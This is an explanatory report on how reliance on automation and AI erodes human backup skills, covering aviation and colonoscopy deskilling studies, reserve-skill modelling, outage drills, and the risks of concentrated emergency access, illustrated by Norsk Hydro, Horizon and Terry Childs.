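In a study published in 2014, Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

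Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. They may have lost skills by not thinking about the flight, or they may pay less attention whenever they fly. Margondai and colleagues call the aviation literature the best-established template for this kind of loss. A study of 16 pilots without earlier scores for comparison is limited support for that claim, although the result fits Arthur's finding that mental skills fade faster than physical ones.

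Larger studies suggest that hand control suffers as well. In a study published in 2016, Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, following the instruments down towards the runway. Gan and Gan report that recent practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. In a 2010 simulator study, Ebbatson and colleagues measured how smoothly pilots moved the controls as well as how closely they kept to the flight path, and found that very recent manual flying was related to how pilots handled the controls.

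These results do not necessarily conflict with Casner's, because a pilot can fly less precisely than a colleague who practised last week and still fly acceptably. The more useful lesson for an employer is that a long career does not make up for a lack of recent practice, so total flight hours are a poor guide to who is ready to take over.

All three studies compared different pilots at a single point in time, and none followed the same pilots as their practice declined. Haslbeck and Hoermann's title says that automation "erodes" flying skills, but pilots who fly little by hand also differ in other ways. For example, long-haul pilots make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, regardless of how much they use the autopilot.

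### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots live on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used the days without it to see whether the doctors' unaided work had changed.

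The study compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months or so before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software's arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards, when working without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

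The most serious weakness is that the trial had no comparison group. It assigned the software by date, so all 19 doctors used it, and nobody worked through the same winter without it. Anything else that changed that winter could have caused the decline.

The patients did change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The new patients were somewhat younger, which would tend to lower detection because adenomas are far more common after 60, but more of them were men, which should have raised it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for being over or under 60. However, they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. Zhou (2025), in the critical appraisal *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,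 thinks that differences between the patients probably still affected the result.

Zhou also points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. Doctors who hurry find fewer adenomas, and these doctors may well have had less time for each examination because they did nearly twice as many in the same period.

With the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. Helpful software should have raised the rate if the doctors and patients had stayed the same. A drop in the share of patients with adenomas would explain the low rates with and without the software, and so would doctors becoming less thorough whether or not it was on.

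Critics have also objected that other measures of quality did not clearly worsen. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance. This objection is weak, because the drop is about 20%, almost the same proportion as the drop in the main measure, and the study was too small to measure it precisely. The number of advanced adenomas found stayed at 0.06 per examination. That is reassuring for patients, but advanced adenomas tend to be larger and easier to see, so a small loss of attention might not affect how many are found.

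The study included only 19 doctors, so a few of them could sway the result. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

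Even if the decline is real, lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and they still did 648 colonoscopies without the software in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first. Skills that someone has used for decades and still uses every week should not fade noticeably in three months.

A change in habits is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. In an earlier experiment that they cite, people's eyes moved less when software was marking polyps. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, propose that doctors redirect their attention to other parts of the examination, such as making sure they have seen the whole surface of the bowel. In either case, the doctors might still be able to find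 the missed adenomas if they searched as they used to.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied in the same issue as van de Sande and colleagues, calling their study "hypothesis-generating" and saying that better trials must establish whether the effect is real. According to the Czech press report *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí* (Centrum.cz), Romańczyk has also said that the team could not tell whether doctors saw less without AI or did the examination differently. Some journalists have been less careful, such as Lenharo (2026), who wrote in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that evidence suggests deskilling by AI "is starting to happen" in medicine and other fields.

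### Later colonoscopy studies

A Japanese study found no decline in doctors' detection rates when they worked without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed 53 doctors from 2021 to 2023 at a centre where half the examination rooms had AI software. They matched patients with similar characteristics from the two kinds of room, 4,712 in all. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, while the others did not change significantly.

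This study was larger and much longer than the Polish one, but it also lacked doctors who never used the software. Doctors may have improved with experience over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill. The matching also did not make the patients fully comparable. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without the software and 0.7% of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group attributes this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients, and says that the research so far does not allow definite conclusions about deskilling.

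The closest thing to a replication came from Norway, and it shared an author, Mori, with the Polish study. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

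| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was taken away, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Three of the experienced doctors did worse than before and three did better.

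Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this may be compatible with the Polish result because they tested doctors who no longer had the software, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The decline could therefore be a habit that disappears once people stop using the software. This would fit the idea that the Polish doctors' attention changed rather than their skill. But it does not explain the Japanese results, because those doctors also moved between rooms with and without the software.

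The Norwegian study has its own limits as a test of skill loss. The experienced doctors did not find more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Their results also have a margin of error wide enough to include a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The study counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so it would have missed a decline in spotting smaller ones.

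### Skills that people never learn

Two randomised experiments tested how using AI affects people who are still learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger one, which involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer, and the rest without AI. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

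During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. In the exam, users of the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than pupils without AI. The hint-giving version largely removed this harm, but its users did no better in the exam than pupils without AI. An employer who judges trainees by the work they produce with AI could seriously misjudge what they can do alone.

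Shen and Tamkin ran a similar experiment for the AI company Anthropic, published in January 2026 as *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 software developers, most early in their careers, to complete tasks with a programming library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The developers with AI finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

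Developers who asked the assistant to explain things scored better than those who had it write the code. The explanations may not have caused the difference, because the developers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious and learned more anyway.

The participants in both experiments had not mastered the material beforehand and took the tests soon after practising, so the results are not evidence of skill decay. They matter most for backup operators hired after automation, the later generation that worried Bainbridge. A veteran may need only a refresher, but a recruit who has always worked with the system may never have been able to do the job alone. Employers should therefore report test results separately for people hired before and after the system was introduced.

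### A study that could settle the question

Research on disuse leaves little doubt that people lose skills they do not practise, and the randomised experiments give good evidence that AI can stop beginners from learning. It is much less certain that using AI at work makes experienced professionals worse at working without it. The aviation studies suggest that practice matters but do not isolate the effect of automation, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results.

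A decisive study would randomly assign half the professionals to start using the AI system and half to wait a year, whereas the Polish trial randomly assigned dates. Both groups would take the same unaided tests before the start and every three months afterwards, so that a change in patients or workload would affect both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, the researchers would need about 820 unaided examinations from each group at each comparison. In practice they would need more, because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results.

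To find out why performance fell, researchers could add recorded examinations in which they already know where every adenoma is. The doctors would mark what they see, and the researchers would count hits and false alarms. If doctors do worse in ordinary work but still do well on the recordings, they have kept the skill and changed how they work. The researchers would then take the system away from some of the doctors for several months and test them again. The faster these doctors recover, the more likely it is that their performance fell because of habit rather than lost skill.

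To measure the effect of long disuse, the study would have to include people who stop doing the work by hand altogether. The colonoscopy doctors never stopped, so we can learn little from their results about a backup operator who has only watched for two years. Gan and Gan propose linking repeated tests of people's unaided performance to records of the work they actually do, which would show how much practice they had before each test.

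An employer can run a small trial by introducing a new system to half the team first. Thirty operators are too few to detect a small decline in skill but may be enough to detect a large one. The employer must test everyone before the system arrives, since nobody can reconstruct a baseline later.

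## Setting the practice that keeps operators ready

Employers should start planning practice by deciding which errors people must catch without the system, what share of them, how many false alarms are acceptable, and how long people must keep this up before help arrives. Employers often set a number of hours or courses instead, because these are easy to count. A plan for staff to "review the changes by hand" leaves all four decisions open. A more useful plan would require reviewers to catch 90% of faulty software updates, while wrongly stopping no more than 5% of sound ones, for the two weeks it takes to restore the scanner. The employer can then test whether reviewers meet that standard.

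Gan and Gan have a method for turning such a requirement into an amount of skill. In their model, staff review work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. The staff are approvers until the checker stops, when they become backup operators who have to find the errors without it.

### Calculating the reserve

The method uses *d′*, which measures how well someone tells faults from sound cases and is also used in the tests for lost skill. To catch 90% of faults while wrongly stopping 5% of sound cases, reviewers need a *d′* of z(90%) − z(5%) = 1.28 + 1.65 ≈ 2.93.

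When several independent sources of evidence help to find an error, the squares of their *d′* values add up. The required *d′* of 2.93 is 8.56 when squared. In Gan and Gan's illustration, people without special training contribute 0.25 of this, so trained skill has to supply the other 8.31 when the checker is down. To catch only half of the faults, trained skill would have to supply 2.46, less than a third as much. To catch 90% of faults, it would have to supply 4.26 if the organisation could tolerate false alarms on 20% of sound cases.

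The organisation also has to allow for skill that fades before new training takes effect. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that starts when the checker fails takes four periods to have any effect. Staff must then rely on the skill they already have during the period of the failure and the next three.

| Periods since the failure | Skill, starting at 1 | Skill, starting at 1.372 |
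|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

The starting level of 1.372 is 1 ÷ 0.9³. In other cases, the employer finds the starting level by dividing the required skill by the share of skill that remains after each period, once for every period after the first until training takes effect. At these rates, reviewers who must catch 90% of faults in the last period have to catch about 96% at the start.

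The 10% and the four periods are made-up figures. An employer can estimate its own rate of loss by retesting the same people after several months, and can estimate the delay from how long earlier trainees took to become competent. It needs a smaller reserve if trainees are about to qualify, or if doing the work by hand all day during an outage restores people's skill. It needs a larger reserve if staff leave.

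A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures *d′* to within about half a point either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a team that catches half of the faults from one that catches 90%, but not to detect the skill lost in a single period. The calculation also covers only one kind of error at a time, and doesn't cover operators' knowledge of the current situation or the speed of their decisions, which need separate tests.

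### How a better checker can weaken its backup

Gan and Gan also simulated how much skill an organisation would choose to keep with checkers of different quality. Each organisation bears the full harm of every error it misses, foresees that skills will fade, and chooses the cheapest combination of practice, training and missed errors. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time. Reviewers wrongly stop 5% of sound cases throughout.

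| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker catches nearly everything until the checker fails, after which it catches just over a fifth. The organisation starts retraining immediately, and most of the gap closes within ten periods.

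Operator skill is worth less to an organisation whose checker already finds almost everything. In the model, the level of skill paired with the weakest checker raises detection from 47% to 87% while that checker works. The same skill would raise detection only from 99.1% to 99.9% with the best checker. The organisation therefore stops paying for it, even though it knows the checker will sometimes fail.

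This can be a reasonable choice. Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During outages, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, while the other misses 23.0%. The better choice depends on how much harm a bad outage can do. The averages also assume that errors are no more common during outages, but a faulty update could both disable the checker and introduce errors, and an attacker could wait for an outage.

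An organisation can instead set a minimum level of skill. In the simulation, staff must be able to catch at least half of the errors whenever the checker fails. Organisations with the two weaker checkers already keep enough skill to meet this requirement, so it costs them nothing extra. With the best checker, it adds about 15% to total costs.

None of these figures comes from a real organisation, and Gan and Gan chose the rates of learning, forgetting and failure for illustration. The general result also depends on people and the checker being substitutes. Some tools instead make an expert's interpretation more valuable, and improving those tools could give an employer more reason to invest in skill.

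### Practice floors in nuclear power and aviation

Some regulators already set a minimum amount of practice. eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (1987, since amended), part of the US federal regulations, requires operators of nuclear power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep an active licence. A shift counts only if the operator fills a post that requires the licence and is responsible for its duties, so watching a colleague is not enough. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of shift work under a licensed operator before they return, including a full tour of the plant and all required shift-turnover procedures.

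These shifts amount to 56 to 60 hours in three months, mostly at a plant that is running normally. They keep operators familiar with the plant but give them little practice with emergencies, which the regulations cover separately. Every operator must pass an operating test each year, and a written examination as part of a requalification programme lasting up to two years. The standard programme includes yearly practice in handling a loss of coolant, electrical power or feedwater. Every two years, operators practise other events, such as a malfunction in an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. They can use a simulator for anything they do not do at the plant. A plant may replace the standard list with an approved programme based on an analysis of the job.

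Airline pilots have a simpler minimum. Gan and Gan report that US rules require a pilot serving on an aircraft type to have made at least three take-offs and landings in it in the previous 90 days. The rule ensures recent practice in two demanding parts of a flight, but pilots can meet it without ever flying by hand at cruising altitude, where the Air France 447 crew had to take over.

In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand, both in training and on ordinary flights, but it did not set a minimum. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had not determined whether manual flying had increased and was poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew by hand. FAA officials estimated that pilots used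 automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported that figure.

The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines. Only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these told pilots to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said its pilots rarely or never flew in them. None of the airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend flying manually. A pilot who did evaluations for the FAA said most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during a test, to reduce the chance of a mistake.

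The auditors also cited a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots. Although 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, their average scores on basic manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, below the 4 needed to meet the FAA's standard. An employer therefore cannot rely on what operators say about their own practice.

The FAA replied that it had always required training in manual flying and had recently strengthened the rules. From 2019, airlines had to train pilots in manually flown departures and arrivals, recovery from stalls, and loss of reliable airspeed readings, the failure that began the Air France accident. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General answered that the FAA had not shown how it knew this training would be enough. The audit is ten years old and provides little evidence about what airlines do now, but it shows how an employer can encourage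 practice for years without finding out whether anyone does it.

Gan and Gan suggest that other organisations borrow three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular test without the system, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors people must catch. An employer would have to start with a guess, such as one unaided day a month, and require more if test scores fell below the required level.

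### Real work, simulators and planted errors

Doing live cases by hand exposes operators to the full variety of the job, including details no trainer would think to invent. It also takes time, and where the system is more accurate than the person, it can lead to worse decisions. For work that can wait a few minutes, the operator can decide first and then see the system's answer before anyone acts. This gives the operator immediate feedback, and a colleague can settle the cases where the operator and the system disagree. This is harder to do when a pilot practises manual flight with passengers aboard, because the pilot's inputs take effect immediately.

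The main weakness of live work as practice is that it includes few system failures. If a system fails once in 1,000 decisions, an operator who handles 20 ordinary cases a week by hand will see about one case a year that the system would get wrong. Handling ordinary cases maintains the general skill of doing the job, which is most of what reserve staff need, but it does little to prepare someone whose job is to diagnose faults.

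Trainers can stage a failure in a simulator whenever they want, and mistakes made there hurt nobody. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis that found medical trainees learned certain skills better from simulation with deliberate practice than from traditional clinical training. For many AI systems, a simulator can be as simple as a set of past incidents with the system's answers hidden.

Simulator training can be too predictable, though. A 2013 study summarised in the aviation audit tested pilots on abnormal events as airlines often scripted them in training, and on less predictable versions closer to a real flight. Pilots' practised responses did not carry over well to the less predictable versions. Trainers can reduce this problem by varying the fault and its timing, and by sometimes running a session with no fault.

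Planted errors suit operators who watch or review a stream of cases. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling screeners afterwards whether they caught them. Screeners see threats more often, and their employer can continually measure how many they catch. Gan and Gan suggest planting errors in the same way in research produced by AI systems, for example by reversing a sign or using an unsuitable statistical test in an analysis that experts have already verified.

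Planting errors tests only whether operators detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. It also gives them no practice in making repairs. The employer needs a reliable record of every planted error and a way to remove each one before it can do harm, because a planted error that reaches a live system can do the same damage as any other.

Most backup operators need a combination of kinds of practice. A remote assistant could answer planted questions during normal shifts and practise rare emergencies in a simulator. A reserve clerk needs regular sessions of real data entry at full speed, and an on-call engineer needs practice diagnosing unfamiliar faults.

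### Who pays for the practice

Practice reduces an employer's output today, and the benefit may come years later or not at all. The model by Singh and colleagues weighs this loss against the value of having a skilled worker to fall back on. In the model, the firm must involve a worker more just to keep their skill from falling when the AI is more reliable, because workers get some of their practice from the AI's failures. With the learning and forgetting rates in the paper's illustrations, a worker needs to take part in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails only 5% of the time.

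If workers cannot leave, the firm involves its least skilled workers most. They have the most to learn, so each hour of involvement adds more skill, and raising their skill adds less to the wage bill. The firm wants each worker to be just skilled enough to take over. It lets anyone above that level lose some skill, because the extra skill would cost more in wages than it adds to the worker's value as a fallback.

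The pattern can reverse when workers are free to move between two firms that pay the same market wage. A firm can then attract people by offering work that builds their skill. This gives it a reason to offer more of that work to its more skilled workers, at least among those still less capable than the AI, because involving them reduces output less and additional skill raises their future pay more. The least skilled workers, who would struggle most if the AI failed, may then get the least practice.

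This reversal depends on workers caring enough about learning when they choose a job. If they care little, firms invest less in workers who might leave than in workers who have to stay, because a rival can hire a trained worker without having paid for the training. The model also leaves out much of what affects pay and careers, so it is better for identifying incentives than for predicting what a given firm will do. One practical use is to check who gets the unaided work, since a team's average hours could hide people who get none. A legal minimum like the one for reactor operators also reduces the advantage of hiring workers trained elsewhere, because every employer has to pay for practice.

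An employer has even less reason to pay for practice if other people suffer most of the harm. In Gan and Gan's simulation with the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps so little skill among its staff that they catch 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% at an organisation that bears all of it.

Liability can shift some of that harm back to the employer and may also show which firms have kept their skills. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) considers a professional firm, such as an audit practice, that promises to pay its client if an AI error gets through. A firm with practised staff expects to pay less often than one without, so the promise costs it less. If unskilled firms cannot afford to make the same promise, clients can treat it as evidence of skill.

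A firm's promise to pay is worth only as much as the firm can afford, so firms turn to insurers. A firm that passes 90% of the cost to an insurer can promise ten times as much. But if the insurer charges skilled and unskilled firms the same premium, the difference in cost between them is only a tenth as large for each pound promised. The larger promise is therefore no better evidence of skill than the smaller one the firm could make without insurance.

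An insurer can restore the difference by auditing training logs, drills and staffing, and charging unskilled firms more. In Bauer's model, the range of jobs for which a promise distinguishes skilled firms from unskilled ones is proportional to:

firm's own capital + (1 + insurer's mark-up) × audit accuracy × insurer's capital

Audit accuracy runs from 0, when the insurer never audits, to 1, when its audits are perfect. With 1.2 units of the firm's capital, 1.8 of the insurer's and a mark-up of 25%, the result is 1.2 without audits and 3.45 with perfect ones. More insurance money alone does not widen this gap.

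These are scenario values, and Bauer has not tested the model on real insurance contracts. An insurer would also need a good way to judge operators' skill, and scores from regular unaided tests would be better evidence than a log of completed courses. An employer that already has these scores could ask for a lower premium, which would help pay for the practice.

### Norsk Hydro's return to manual work

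Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, lost the use of much of its computer network in March 2019. Ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, had spread through the company overnight. Hydro disconnected its plants from one another and switched to manual work where it could. Staff posted paper notices at entrances telling colleagues not to connect their computers. Hydro refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups.

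The effects differed greatly between parts of the company. The aluminium smelters kept running close to normal, with more manual work. The business that shapes aluminium into finished profiles depended more on its connection to production systems and ran at about half its capacity in the first days. After a week it was at 70% to 80%, except for the unit that makes building systems, which was almost at a standstill. Hydro postponed its quarterly results by more than a month and estimated the cost for the first half of 2019 at 550 to 650 million kroner (then about £50 million to £60 million).

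The BBC reported that some long-retired workers came back to help Hydro run production lines the old way. A company cannot count on such help for long, because the people who learned the work before automation grow older and fewer every year. Hydro had also lost ordinary computers, and its staff still understood the machines. A company whose AI system had made the operating decisions for ten years might have less knowledge to draw on.

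### Rehearsing a long outage

One proposal from AI safety discussions would require organisations to show that they could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with their present staff, while staying within agreed limits on safety and errors.

A 72-hour drill's main advantage over a short one is that it involves everyone. Three days contain nine 8-hour shifts, so an organisation cannot pass by using its best crew on a quiet morning. It needs people who can work at night, hand over information at each shift change and get enough rest. But no particular evidence supports the 72-hour figure. Norsk Hydro was still far from normal after 72 hours, while an air traffic control centre could suffer enormous disruption in six hours. An organisation should base the drill's length on how long it would take to restore the system or bring in outside help.

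Starting with a full live test is dangerous. Managers can first talk through an outage around a table, which takes few resources and often exposes missing phone numbers or passwords. They can then rehearse it in a simulator, and later switch off the system's control of one part of the operation at a quiet time. During a live drill, the system can keep running in the background, ready to take over again if people get into trouble. Managers should agree beforehand on the conditions for stopping the drill.

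#### Triggers and authority

Everyone should know in advance what starts the switch to manual work. In a chemical plant where AI chooses the temperatures and flow rates, for example, the triggers could include:

- missing or corrupted sensor data, or repeated swings after the AI changes a setting
- a pressure, temperature or gas reading that approaches the limit for an automatic shutdown
- an operator's judgement that the AI's advice conflicts with what the equipment is doing, or a suspicion that someone has tampered with it

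If any of these occurs, staff switch the AI off or limit it to giving advice. The plant's separate safety equipment stays on because it does not depend on the AI.

The operator at the controls should have the authority to declare the failure without first reaching a manager or the AI team. The shift supervisor can then decide how long to continue by hand and when to shut the plant down. Security staff investigate and contain any attack but should not be able to veto an urgent safety decision. Some declarations will prove unnecessary, and if managers punish operators for them, the next operator may wait too long.

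#### Time to stable manual operation

The most important result of a drill is how long people take to reach stable manual operation. Timing should start at the trigger and end only when the process has stayed within its limits for an agreed time. Ending it at the operator's first action would hide much of the difficulty, as it does in studies of drivers. A plant might aim for 30 minutes, then discover in a drill that junior staff do not know the normal settings because the AI has always chosen them.

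Drills should remove whatever a real failure would remove. If the AI normally sorts alarms, operators have to practise with the unsorted list. If it writes the work instructions, they need to find the paper procedures and check that these still match the equipment. The organisation can record errors per shift, work completed, and the share of staff who have taken part in a drill in the past year. Staff who have only read the plan should not count towards that share.

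#### Bringing the system back

Managers under pressure to resume normal work may reconnect a system before anyone knows why it failed. It may then fail again, as the flight-planning computer at Swanwick did. Staff should therefore find the cause, test the repair on the case that triggered the failure, and check any data entered by hand during the outage.

The system can then return as an adviser while people still make the decisions. Staff compare its answers with their own for an agreed period and investigate important differences before letting it act alone again. Restoring one part of the operation at a time may be best, so that a repeat of the fault does less damage. This stage also gives operators unaided practice on real cases, provided they write down their decisions before seeing the system's. An employer whose system rarely fails could schedule a few days of this practice every year.

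## How emergency access concentrates control

Even a well-practised operator needs permission to act, and the employer has to decide how much to give. The table ranks the possible powers from narrowest to broadest, using robotaxis as the example.

| Power | Example | What it reaches | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | A remote assistant tells a waiting car that the junction is clear | One decision by one car | Until the car has crossed |
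| Steer or stop one instance | A remote driver moves a stuck car to the kerb | One car | Until the car drives itself again |
| Stop the whole service | A manager halts every car in a city | Every car, but only to halt it | Until someone restarts the service |
| Change core logic or seed data | An engineer rewrites the software that all the cars run | Every car, including those added later | Until someone finds the change and reverses it |

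The ranking measures control, not immediate harm. Halting a hospital's prescribing system for a day could hurt more people than a small change to its code. But everyone notices a halt, and the person who orders it gains no control over what the system prescribes afterwards.

Some actions fall between these levels. Waymo's new setting for power cuts, for example, changes the behavior of many cars, but only in one region and in a way engineers designed beforehand. An employer can rank such settings by how many copies of the system they affect and whether they expire automatically.

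Organisations that rent AI from a supplier may be unable to give their own staff much privileged access. *A Framework for Institutional AI Resilience*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by an independent researcher, grades an organisation's control over an AI system by who can change the system without the organisation's consent and who can revoke the organisation's access. This test is one person's opinion, but it is easy to apply. For example, a hospital's engineers might be able to edit a rented model's standing instructions, while only the supplier can change its weights.

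### Why a rescue may require changing the system

Operators who can only answer, steer or stop can limit the harm from a fault, but they cannot fix the fault itself. If a benefits office's AI system has the wrong income limit and refuses people who qualify, staff can overturn refusals one at a time or switch the system off and process claims by hand. Restarting it will not help because every copy has the same limit, just as both computers at Swanwick failed on the same flight plan. Someone has to correct the limit to restore the full service.

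A clerk who wrongly overturns a refusal makes one mistake, but an engineer who enters the wrong limit causes a mistake on every later claim that falls between that limit and the correct one. If the office handles 2,000 claims a day and 1% of them fall in that range, the engineer's error produces 20 wrong decisions a day, or 1,800 in three months. If the office also trains its next system on this one's decisions, the new system could learn the wrong limit even if someone had since corrected it in the old one.

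Colleagues may not notice when someone uses emergency access to change an AI system's instructions or weights. A clerk's override appears in the claimant's file, but refusals caused by a wrong limit look like any others. A colleague with a copy of the standing instructions can read them, but model weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them what a change will do. Tests may reveal the effect, but only if they include the right kind of case.

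An emergency makes it harder to catch a bad change. Staff want the service back, so they may examine a repair less closely than a routine update, and they have little reason to review it again later if it seems to work. An engineer may forget to remove a temporary shortcut, and a dishonest one can pass off an unrelated change as part of the repair.

### Seed data and the correct state

After a serious failure, engineers often rebuild a system from stored data and check the result against reference records. Whoever chooses those records decides what the check will accept. If someone has deleted a thousand customers from the reference copy, a rebuild that matches it will also leave them out, and the check will show no error. To find the missing customers, the organisation needs evidence outside that person's control, such as bank statements or the customers' own receipts.

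The British Post Office's Horizon accounting system shows how much can depend on such records. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, had to cover shortfalls in their Horizon accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them. Mr Justice Fraser examined the system's reliability in the High Court of Justice's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019). According to a Post Office briefing for a board subcommittee, he found a "material risk" that software bugs had caused shortfalls, and found that Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, had broad ability to edit branch data remotely under "inadequate" controls.

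Fujitsu could even rebuild a branch's transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The wrongful convictions came mainly from faulty software and prosecutors who trusted it, and do not show that anyone tampered with the accounts. But subpostmasters who disputed a shortfall had to argue against records that someone else could change unseen. Computer Weekly later reported that the court victory had opened the way to overturning 73 convictions, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

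Altered training data can cause the same problem for an AI model. A person who adds, removes or relabels examples can change what the model learns while the model still behaves normally in most tests. If engineers retrain it on the same altered data, the new model is likely to have the same fault, and they may take the agreement between the old and new models as evidence that both are right.

### When few people can make the repair

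As skills fade and fewer people learn the work, an organisation may end up with only one or two people who can repair its system. It cannot easily dismiss them. It also has trouble checking their work, since colleagues may approve a repair without understanding it well enough to judge it.

The ability to check repairs disappears faster than the ability to make them. Suppose each person who understands the system is reachable 70% of the time, independently of the others.

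| People who understand the system | Someone can make a repair | Someone else can also check it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.8% | 97% |
| 3 | 97% | 78% |
| 2 | 91% | 49% |
| 1 | 70% | 0% |

If a team shrinks from five to two, managers can still get a repair nine times out of ten, so they may not notice much difference. But about half the time, nobody will be able to check the repair. The real figures are likely to be worse, because a public holiday or a network outage can make everyone hard to reach at once.

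A specialist may also benefit from being the only one who understands the system, because training a colleague or writing clear instructions makes the specialist easier to replace. Most specialists may never exploit this position, but a manager who depends on one for daily work may hesitate to ask for a password or a second opinion.

### Terry Childs and San Francisco's network

In 2005, San Francisco put its principal network engineer, Terry Childs, in charge of FiberWAN, a new fibre-optic network for city departments. During the first months, other network engineers could see its configurations (the instructions that made it work), and Childs's assistant also had the administrative password. According to the California Court of Appeal's *The People v. Terry Childs* (2013), Childs was the only person with administrative access from spring 2007. The password had changed, and the backup configurations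 were no longer on a server that colleagues could use. Childs therefore controlled both the network and the data needed to rebuild it.

His manager, Herbert Tong, knew this made Childs a single point of failure. But Childs worked hard, the city wanted the network finished, and Tong feared Childs would do less work if challenged. Tong hoped to move him to another project before the problem became serious. When Childs took long periods off, he left Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened to show he had not used them, so he never found out whether they worked.

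Childs also stored the core configurations only in memory that was erased if the power failed. In March 2008, a fire cut power to two network sites. The city had refused his earlier requests for equipment to manage these sites remotely, calling it unnecessary and insecure. After the fire, he installed his own, with modems that let him restore the network from home and also enter it without leaving a record. The emergency gave him a practical reason to create this access, and he kept it afterward.

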